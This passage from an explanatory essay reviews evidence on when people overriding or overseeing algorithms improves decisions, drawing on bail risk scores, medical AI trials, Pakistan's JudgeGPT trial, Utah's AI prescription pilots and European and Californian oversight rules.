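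The defendants a strict judge releases may cause less trouble simply because she releases fewer people. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores. A judge who disagreed with the algorithm only about how many people to release would do just as well as the algorithm in this comparison.

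The researchers filled in the missing outcomes for jailed defendants by using the near-random assignment of judges, as the New York studies had done. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, and the researchers used the pattern across judges to estimate what would have happened if the court had released all of them.

On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. In the 2025 journal version, Angelova and colleagues report the same split and add that the better judges' overrides were fairer as well as more accurate. The findings were similar when the researchers counted only new arrests for violent crimes,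 so a special concern with violence doesn't explain the weaker judges' results.

The better judges had about as much experience as the others and similar politics, but far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants with similar records. The difference seems to come from how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave much more importance to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave much more to demographic factors such as race. After news that another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, the weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable drop in misconduct.

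Letting only the best judges override the algorithm would be difficult, because the estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to identify them reliably. The study also provides little evidence about what a judge can learn from meeting a defendant, because judges in this city usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and generally lasted less than five minutes.

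### Two trials of the same score

Researchers have tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) by randomly choosing which cases come with a score. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports on 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets a defendant go without paying.

Random assignment lets researchers compare the number of mistakes even though nobody knows how each person given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Suppose a judge without the score gives signature bonds to 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 560 of those people return to court while 140 don't. In a second group of 1,000, a judge with the score gives 720 signature bonds, and 578 people return while 142 don't. Because chance formed the groups, each should contain about the same number of people who would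 return on a signature bond. The second judge gave signature bonds to 18 more of them, so she must have imposed needless cash bail on about 18 fewer. She also gave signature bonds to two more people who didn't return, so she made about 16 fewer mistakes overall.

The real trial found no significant improvement. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar trial in four Utah counties, using 9,855 first arrests. The table shows how often the judges' decisions agreed with the PSA's recommendations in each place. "Lenient" means no cash bail. The last Utah row is the remainder after subtracting the other three.

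| Share of cases | Wisconsin, score hidden | Wisconsin, score shown | Utah, score hidden | Utah, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and score both lenient | 54.1% | 57.3% | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| Judge lenient, score strict | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Judge strict, score lenient | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Judge and score both strict | 15.8% | 18.2% | 29.0% | 30.3% |

In Wisconsin, the judge agreed with about 70% of the score's recommendations without seeing them and about 76% after seeing them. A court that reported only the second figure would make the score look much more influential than it was. The score's recommendations were also harsher than the judge's decisions. Always following them would have led to significantly more mistakes about missed court dates and violent crime, mainly because more people would have faced unnecessary cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues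 found that replacing the judge with a language model would also have made decisions worse.

This result is hard to compare with the one from the mid-Atlantic city, where Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed. The Wisconsin comparison didn't, so if Dane County's table for turning scores into recommendations set the threshold for cash bail too low, the recommendations would produce many needless cash bails even if the scores ranked defendants correctly.

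In Utah the judges were much harsher than the score. They decided from paper files, with no hearing, and imposed cash bail against a lenient recommendation in about half of all cases. Seeing the score made them somewhat more lenient. Whether that was an improvement depends on how harmful one thinks cash bail is. When Imai and colleagues treated cash bail as more harmful, they found decisions made with the score preferable under a wider range of other assumptions.

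A risk score estimates only what a defendant will do if released. Of two people with the same high risk, one might stay out of trouble if the court imposed cash bail, while the other would be arrested again either way. A third person, with a low risk, might be arrested only because of the bail, for example after losing a job while in jail. A judge who notices that this person has a job has a reason to depart from the recommendation even if the risk score is perfect.

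### Overrides that aren't about risk

When judges in Virginia overrule the state's sentencing tool, their decision can be defensible even if it is a poor prediction. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges gave longer sentences to people with high risk scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but found no solid evidence that reoffending fell. This was partly because judges were often lenient with young offenders, whose youth raises their scores but may also be a reason to punish them less. If judges had always followed the tool, they would have sent more young people to prison.

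Judges also have to think about blame. If a released defendant commits a murder, the judge's name may be in the newspaper, but a needless detention rarely makes the news. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines whether a recommendation changes this. Judges in Kentucky could already see each defendant's risk level. In June 2011, the state began recommending no money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk, without changing how it calculated risk.

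Lenient decisions became about 50% more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants once judges received a recommendation as well as a prediction. The recommendation shouldn't have had any effect if judges cared only about the prediction. Part of the increase may have come from the new policy's requirement that judges consider the risk level, which some had been ignoring. After allowing for that, Albright attributes a 30% to 40% increase in borderline cases to the recommendation itself. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced only minor charges and had no risk factors, although judges could hardly have learned anything new about them from the risk level.

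Albright's explanation is that judges worry less about a mistake when they can share the blame for it. Judges might also have taken the recommendation as a sign of what the state wanted, which would have had much the same effect. Either way, whoever decides which scores lead to which recommendations can change how many people go free without improving the predictions.

The evidence on parole is more favourable to human discretion. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) studies parole officers who could change the supervision level an algorithm recommended. When officers chose a stricter level, reoffending consistently fell. This doesn't prove they picked the right people, because closer supervision might also have reduced reoffending among other parolees.

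### Doctors with a language model

Medical trials can compare doctors, an AI model and the two together on the same cases with known answers. In a 2024 trial, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Half could use GPT-4 along with their usual reference tools, and half had only the usual tools. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who didn't have it.

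The doctors with GPT-4 therefore had access to better answers but often didn't benefit from them. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told *The New York Times* that doctors tended not to listen when the model disagreed with them. Many also asked it narrow questions, as they would a search engine, instead of giving it the whole case. The researchers had written a careful prompt when they tested the model alone, so the doctors may have needed training in how to use it as much as a greater willingness to reconsider their own diagnoses.

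In a trial with 70 clinicians, released as a preprint in 2025, Selin Everett and colleagues changed how clinicians and AI worked together. The clinician and a specially designed AI system each assessed the case. The system then summarized where they agreed and disagreed and commented on both views, and the clinician gave a final answer. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the clinician went first, compared with 75% for clinicians using ordinary resources.

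This is good evidence that how people receive advice affects whether they use it. It is weaker evidence for keeping the clinician, because the AI alone scored 90%. The joint scores weren't statistically significantly different from that, so the trial doesn't show whether the clinicians made the AI's answers better or worse.

A study by Nikolas Zöller and colleagues (2025) combined diagnoses from doctors and five language models on more than 2,000 written cases. Groups containing both were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models. When the models missed a diagnosis, a doctor often had it, as one would expect if doctors and models make different mistakes. The study supports collecting doctors' opinions, but it doesn't show that doctors should be able to overrule the group, because a fixed rule combined the answers and no doctor could change the result.

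All three studies used written cases, so the doctors, like those in the Boston experiment, could not use a patient's appearance as a reason to override a diagnosis.

### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

The largest trial of a language model in courts tested an assistant instead of a tool that recommends decisions. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models that searches Pakistani statutes and past judgments and cites what it finds. They randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. In total, 1,197 judges got JudgeGPT and a course on using it, 180 got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and 182 got only the general course.

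Judges used the tool much more when they were trained on it. Those who took the specific course logged in about 56 times more than the group without access, while those who had the tool but took only the general course logged in about 10 times more. Courts with more trained judges also resolved more cases. In a district with the median share of trained judges, about a fifth, the estimated increase was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. Appeals per resolved case hardly changed.

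The increase is surprisingly large. If it came only from the trained judges, each would have had to resolve nearly a third more cases, yet they sent JudgeGPT only about five prompts a week on average, mostly to look up law or improve their writing. The estimate also comes from comparing districts over a single year after the first judges were trained, and it can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the training course.

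The trial couldn't measure whether judges decided more cases correctly, because higher courts may take years to reverse a bad judgment and many people who lose a case never appeal. Mehmood and colleagues compared judgments that the same judge wrote before and after the training and found some signs of better quality, though a well-written judgment can still reach the wrong result. GPT graded the judgments, but it agreed with two Pakistani lawyers about as often as the lawyers agreed with each other.

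The paper also doesn't report how often judges rejected JudgeGPT's suggestions. About a fifth of prompts asked it to do substantive work, such as assessing the right decision or writing an order without much input from the judge. The judge still had the final say, but a judge who signs a persuasive draft may have done little to check it. Targeted training seems to have moved judges towards safer tasks, such as improving text they had already written.

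### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should lead a person to reject it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested for this bias by having 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose correctly only 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

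Training in AI doesn't seem to stop doctors from being misled by its errors. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI, including how to check its answers. Doctors who received sound advice from a language model scored about 85%, while those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases scored about 73%.

These experiments probably exaggerate how often automation bias does harm, because few hospitals would use a tool that was wrong in half of its cases. Accepting a tool's mistake is also not always a sign of bias, since it is sensible to follow a tool that is usually right when the doctor has no good evidence against it. The mistakes on mammograms are more worrying because the radiologists could see the evidence themselves.

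The bail judges and many of the doctors in Goh's trial erred the other way, by overriding or ignoring good advice. In the formula for when overrides improve decisions, automation bias lowers h, the share of wrong answers that a person reverses, and needless overriding raises f, the share of correct answers reversed. The same person can make both mistakes. Angelova and colleagues cite similar findings from other fields, including a study in which managers who often overrode a hiring test ended up with worse employees.

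Warning people to be more sceptical may not help, because it could raise both h, the share of the algorithm's mistakes that they correct, and f, the share of its correct answers that they wrongly override. If the algorithm is right 90% of the time, a one-point rise in f adds nine times as many mistakes as a one-point rise in h removes. A hospital using such a tool should probably worry more about needless overriding, unless the mistakes doctors fail to catch are much more dangerous than the ones they introduce. If the tool is right only 60% of the time, uncritical acceptance is the greater danger. A low override rate is therefore neither good nor bad by itself, and a court would have to check what happened both in the cases where its judges overrode the algorithm and in those where they didn't.

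Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as text, showed gains. When the person was better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both, perhaps because such people were also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

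Most of those experiments used older AI systems and people with little at stake, so the averages may not apply to a surgeon or judge today. The Wisconsin trial doesn't fit the pattern, because the judge made fewer mistakes than the score and still gained nothing from seeing it. Everett's trial fits better. For a hospital that has ruled out letting AI decide alone, the most important comparison is between doctors with AI and doctors without it, and there the evidence for using AI is fairly encouraging.

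### Does oversight make a bad tool acceptable?

Governments often answer worries about an algorithm by promising that a person will check its output. Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, examined 41 policies of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Such policies allow agencies to use risky algorithms on the condition that people oversee them.
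2. People mostly can't do the overseeing that the policies expect of them.
3. So the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable without protecting anyone from them.

In *State v. Loomis*, the court accepted a secret scoring method partly because a judge would still make the decision. Human oversight can also shift blame from an agency to its staff. If a clerk has two minutes to approve each recommendation and misses an error, the agency can blame the clerk, although nobody could have done the job properly in that time.

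Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is suitable for a decision before using it, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The agency would then need approval through a democratic process. This seems reasonable given that so many bail judges did no better than chance. A court that defends a bad score on the grounds that judges can overrule it should at least know whether they catch the score's mistakes.

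Premise 2 is too strong if it means that oversight never improves decisions. A tenth of the bail judges did better than the algorithm, as did the Wisconsin judge, and the suppliers who adjusted credit limits for little-known customers made fewer bad loans. Oversight may also be worth having even when it doesn't make decisions more accurate on average. A defendant whose record contains someone else's conviction needs a person with the power to correct it. This supports having someone who will listen when a defendant objects much more than it supports having a clerk glance at every case.

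### Losing the skill to overrule

Even a good overseer may get worse with time. In a 1983 paper, *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating routine work leaves people with the unusual cases but takes away the practice that prepared them for them. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, but a doctor who reads fewer scans without help could have the same problem.

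The best-known medical evidence comes from four centres in Poland that introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked only at procedures that doctors did without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after.

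Doctors may have come to rely on the AI and looked less carefully without it. But the study wasn't a randomised trial, and the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, so some of the drop could be a lapse in attention that they would quickly recover from.

If the AI finds more growths than doctors do and is always available, patients might still be better off overall. The doctors' loss of skill matters most if the system fails, or if the hospital relies on them to notice what it misses. Airlines have pilots practise in simulators for this reason. A hospital could have doctors do some colonoscopies without the AI, but they might miss growths that it would have found.

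## Ways of dividing decisions between people and machines

A hospital or court that uses an algorithm has to decide whether a person may overrule it, which cases a person sees and when, and who chooses the algorithm's goal. Most options are versions of five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who sets the goal | Who decides the ordinary case | Who handles the exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The person deciding, within the law | A person who sees the algorithm's output | The same person |
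| Approval | Whoever designs or buys the algorithm | The algorithm, once a person approves | The approver, if he or she notices it |
| Sorting | Whoever sets the line between clear and doubtful cases | The algorithm | A person, if the algorithm passes the case on |
| Public goals | A legislature or public body | The algorithm | Nobody, until the public body changes the rule |
| Appeal | Whoever runs the algorithm | The algorithm | A person, if someone complains |

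Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, use three broader terms. A human in command has final authority over a system, a human in the loop takes part in its decisions, and a human on the loop watches it work and steps in when something goes wrong. They recommend closer human involvement for riskier systems. That makes sense where people are good at catching a system's mistakes, but people make some risky decisions badly. For example, most of the judges in the mid-Atlantic study made bail decisions worse when they overrode the score.

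### Advice and approval

A machine can advise the person who makes a decision, as when a judge sees a risk score before a bail hearing, or it can make the decision itself and leave a person to approve it, as when a clerk only has to click "approve". Advice lets people consider facts that the data leave out, but it fails when they ignore good advice or follow bad advice. Approval saves more time and should stop gross errors, but it fails when approving becomes so easy that nobody checks the decisions.

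In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program had picked out claims where the test didn't match the diagnosis, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna disputed the account and said the system sped up payment for routine tests. But a doctor can't open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors added little to the program's decisions except their signatures.

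Kandikatla and Radeljić cite a warning that a person in the loop may become a "moral crumple zone", who takes the blame for a failure that he or she couldn't have prevented. An agency can test whether the people who approve a machine's decisions are really checking them by slipping in some cases with deliberate errors. Airports test X-ray screeners this way, sometimes adding a fake image of a weapon to the scan of a real bag.

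### Sorting clear cases from doubtful ones

A program can decide the cases where its confidence is high and pass the rest to people, so that people can focus on the cases that need them. Some car lenders already handle loan applications this way. Whether this sorting also reduces mistakes depends on how well the program's confidence matches its accuracy.

A program can decide the cases it is most confident about and pass the rest to a person, but this reduces mistakes only if the person does better than the program on the cases passed on. For example, a program that would get 900 of 1,000 cases right might pass on the 200 it is least confident about to a person who gets 80% of them right. If 70 of the program's 100 mistakes are among those 200, the person makes 40 mistakes instead of 70, and the total falls from 100 to 70. If the program's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, only about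 20 of its mistakes are among the 200. The person still makes 40, so the total rises to about 120. In either case, the mistakes among the cases the program keeps are the hardest to catch, because nobody reviews them.

The best evidence for sorting comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to a system in which an AI program first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and any suspicious areas the program had marked.

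The table combines the detection and workload figures from Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025) with the final results from Jessie Gommers and colleagues (*The Lancet*, 2026). An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next screening is due.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
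| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The trial met its main aim, which was to show that the AI system didn't lead to many more interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the uncertainty ranged from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial doesn't prove that sorting prevents interval cancers. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI, without any sign of missing more cancers. False alarms were about equally common in both groups.

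The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have turned up at a later screening, and some might never have harmed anyone. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were still confined to the place where they began. The trial also can't separate the benefit of sorting from that of the marks on the images, which are a form of advice. Every mammogram was read by at least one radiologist, so the results don't show what would happen if the program cleared low-risk women by itself.

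### Utah's staged handover

In Utah, the arrangement is supposed to change as evidence comes in. The state can waive some of its rules for a limited time so that a company can test an AI product under supervision. In January 2026 it announced a pilot with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) called Doctronic's system the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills. In the same release, a state senator said the partnership reinforced the principle of "doctor, not device".

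A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The system checks a national record of her prescriptions to make sure the one on the bottle is up to date. She then answers questions about side effects, other drugs and recent illnesses, and the system either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

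The stages appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. A newer pilot goes further by letting the company Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for acne creams and gels. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three stages for pilots of that kind.

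| | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla: first acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | A doctor approves every renewal for the first 250 patients | Two doctors approve every prescription |
| Stage 2 | A doctor reviews every renewal afterwards, for the next 1,000 patients | Doctors review prescriptions weekly, afterwards |
| Stage 3 | Doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month | Doctors check at least 10% each month |

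Stage 1 is approval. By stage 3, a program decides, and people check a sample and handle the cases it passes on.

The number of cases in stage 1 limits what it can reveal. If a system makes a dangerous error in a share p of cases, and the errors are independent, the chance of seeing none in n cases is

(1 − p)^n

If one renewal in 100 contains a dangerous error, the chance of getting through 250 without one is 8%. If one in 500 does, the chance is about 61%. The original plan also spread those 250 patients over 192 drugs, little more than one per drug. The state has since tightened the plan, and each group of drugs now moves to stage 2 only after 250 prescriptions in that group and approval from the office.

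Published figures for how often doctors agree with Doctronic's AI vary widely because they measure different things. The highest, 99.2%, comes from the company's study of 500 urgent-care visits, which compared treatment plans and didn't test prescription renewals. The AI's top diagnosis in that study matched the doctor's in 81% of cases. The figures for renewals come from state data on the first five months of Utah's renewal pilot. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found renewal appropriate. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* adds that the AI referred the other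 28% of cases to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 69% of these referrals and thought the rest were overcautious.

Out of 1,000 requests, that would mean the AI recommends about 720 renewals. The first doctor would accept 655 and the second another 43, leaving about 22 that neither would accept. The AI would refer the other 280 requests to a doctor, 87 of them needlessly.

The 97% is the less informative figure because the second doctor reviewed only the disagreements, and so could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, makes a fairer comparison, reporting that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as with each other. But all these reviewers judged renewals using information the AI had gathered, so if it missed a new kidney problem, a doctor could easily agree with a bad recommendation. The reviewers also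 worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent evaluation.

### The objections in Utah

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The board said it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and that every refill requires a fresh assessment of the dose, side effects and whether the drug still works. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, had already told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk. He said medicine is also about "judgment, context, and accountability". In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight.

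Utah refused to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) replied that a doctor was reviewing every renewal and that the program therefore already met the standard of care. This answers the board's objection only for stage 1, because the later stages don't require a doctor to review every renewal.

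The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) offers a better reply by comparing the AI with how renewals work now. According to the memo, doctors often approve refill requests from a queue without looking closely at recent tests, and Utah pharmacists can give emergency refills without the prescriber's approval. If so, some of the assessment that the board wants to protect may already be missing. But the office concedes that incomplete records matter most in chronic care, which is what the pilot covers. It recommends encouraging patients to share their medical records but not requiring them to, removing the heart drug flecainide from the pilot's drug list, and adding checks for blood thinners and some other drugs.

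Even a medically correct renewal can mean that a patient misses a check-up. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) notes that doctors use the expiry of a prescription to get patients in for one. The doctor who first prescribed the drug may not know about the renewal, because Doctronic leaves it to patients to tell their doctors, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). Utah's pilot might help patients who would otherwise stop taking their medicine because they can't get an appointment. But in its status report on the first months, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet and had received no reports of serious safety incidents.

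How much a Utah doctor decides depends on the stage. In stage 1, the doctor can stop a renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. Later, the prescription still carries a doctor's name, but that doctor may have approved only the general protocol. The state says in its published answers that the licensing standards for these doctors are unchanged. Yet the Doctronic agreement, as signed, waives enforcement of several conduct rules against a doctor who relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and doesn't deal with the patient. Patients can still sue. The memo called for removing a clause in Doctronic's terms that denied liability for malpractice, and the state now says its agreements forbid companies from broadly disclaiming liability.

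Doctronic was still in stage 1 after seven months. Its first term ends in October 2026, and the office has to decide whether to extend it. Flecainide and the headache drug butalbital are off the list. A working group of the medical board now meets regularly with the office.

Nolla's pilot runs until October 5, 2027, and covers only adults with acne that isn't severe. It excludes pills and patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding. To leave stage 1, a system of this kind has to agree with doctors at least 95% of the time and never miss a rule that should have stopped it. After a severe adverse event, doctors go back to reviewing every prescription. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) gives different details, saying that one doctor approves prescriptions for the first 100 patients, followed by daily reviews for the next 500 and weekly samples after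 that. Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the product needs federal approval as a medical device, since Utah can waive only its own rules.

### Public goals and machine application

A public body can also set the goal and the threshold openly and let a program apply them, much as happens with the British liver score. This guards against a company or official quietly choosing whose interests count, and it gives people something definite to argue about.

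Dividing decisions between people and machines can fail when the public debates the main aim and leaves the details to specialists. A legislature might decide that courts should detain anyone with more than a 60% risk of a new offence, but the program's makers would still have to decide whether a shoplifting arrest counts as one. The meaning of the threshold can also change without a vote. If the police start making twice as many arrests for minor offences, more people will cross 60% even though their behaviour is the same.

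The public body can correct the rule for next year, but that doesn't help someone it treats wrongly today. Handling exceptions therefore requires adding a right of appeal or some of the discretion this arrangement was meant to limit.

### A right of appeal

Appeals send human reviewers to decisions where someone has noticed a problem, and the person affected often knows which fact is wrong. But many people don't appeal. Suppose a program wrongly refuses 100 benefit claims. If 20 of those people appeal and 15 win, 85 mistakes remain, and these may mostly affect people who are ill, busy or bad at paperwork. People have little reason to appeal against mistakes in their own favour, so an agency that looked only at appeals would miss those. It could also check a random sample of other decisions, as Utah plans to do.

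The best-known legal rule for dividing decisions between people and machines is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

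Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a company might try to avoid it by having an employee click to approve every result. European data protection authorities rejected this in guidelines they adopted in final form in 2018, which say that human involvement counts only if it comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. A regulator may still struggle to prove that an employee who could have changed a decision never really considered doing so.

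Companies can also split a decision, with one calculating a score and another acting on it. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in a case about a woman who had been unable to get a loan. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the borrower could be left without an explanation, because the bank might not know how the score worked and the bureau would not have to tell her. The court didn't specify exactly how much a bank must rely on a score before the rule applies.

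It is hard to contest a decision without knowing how it was made. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court said that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the procedure had used her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, though it might be sufficient to tell her how different data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret has to show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer can see.

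The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in November 2025. Its draft would list the cases in which fully automated decisions are allowed, instead of stating a right not to be subject to them. It would also clarify that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. People could still ask for human intervention afterwards, so the change would mainly make it easier to justify automating the decision.

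The UK has already gone further by replacing its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a change that took effect in February 2026. Companies and public bodies can now make most significant decisions automatically if they tell the people affected and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The act defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, so an employee who only clicks to approve the result should not count. Such decisions were generally banned, with exceptions, but now the organization usually just has to offer these safeguards.

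### Rules that require a person from the start

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, people must be able to oversee "high-risk" AI systems while they are running. These include systems that assess creditworthiness or help judges interpret the law. Makers must design them so that overseers can understand a system's limits, notice automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Organisations that use them must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. After a postponement, these duties start on December 2, 2027 for systems the act lists by use, including those for credit and courts, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

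The EU's AI Act requires a person who can change the outcome, but in most cases that person doesn't have to look at each decision, so one overseer might supervise thousands of them. Remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a watchlist, is an exception. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the act allows some exceptions for the police and border authorities. Two people may still make the same mistake if they see the same blurred image and the same suggested name.

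California's rule for health insurers is narrower and stricter. Since January 2025, an AI tool may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor or another clinician competent in the issue must decide, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. A Cigna-style refusal in 1.2 seconds would be hard to reconcile with this requirement, but to check compliance, a regulator would need records of what the clinician opened and for how long.

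The explicit ban covers only decisions that go against the patient, so it leaves more room for a program to help approve care quickly. This division makes sense if wrongly refusing care is much worse than approving unnecessary treatment. It could still fail if the clinician sees only refusals that a program has already drafted, with reasons attached.

In India, the High Court of Kerala lets AI advise but not decide in the district courts it supervises, and it limits even the advice. Its July 2025 policy forbids judges and staff from ever using AI to arrive at findings, orders or judgments, so a judge must decide the case as well as sign the judgment. They may use approved tools for tasks such as translation, but a qualified translator or a judge must check the result. Courts must also record each use and how someone verified the output, though these records won't reveal a judge who privately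 asks a chatbot how to rule.
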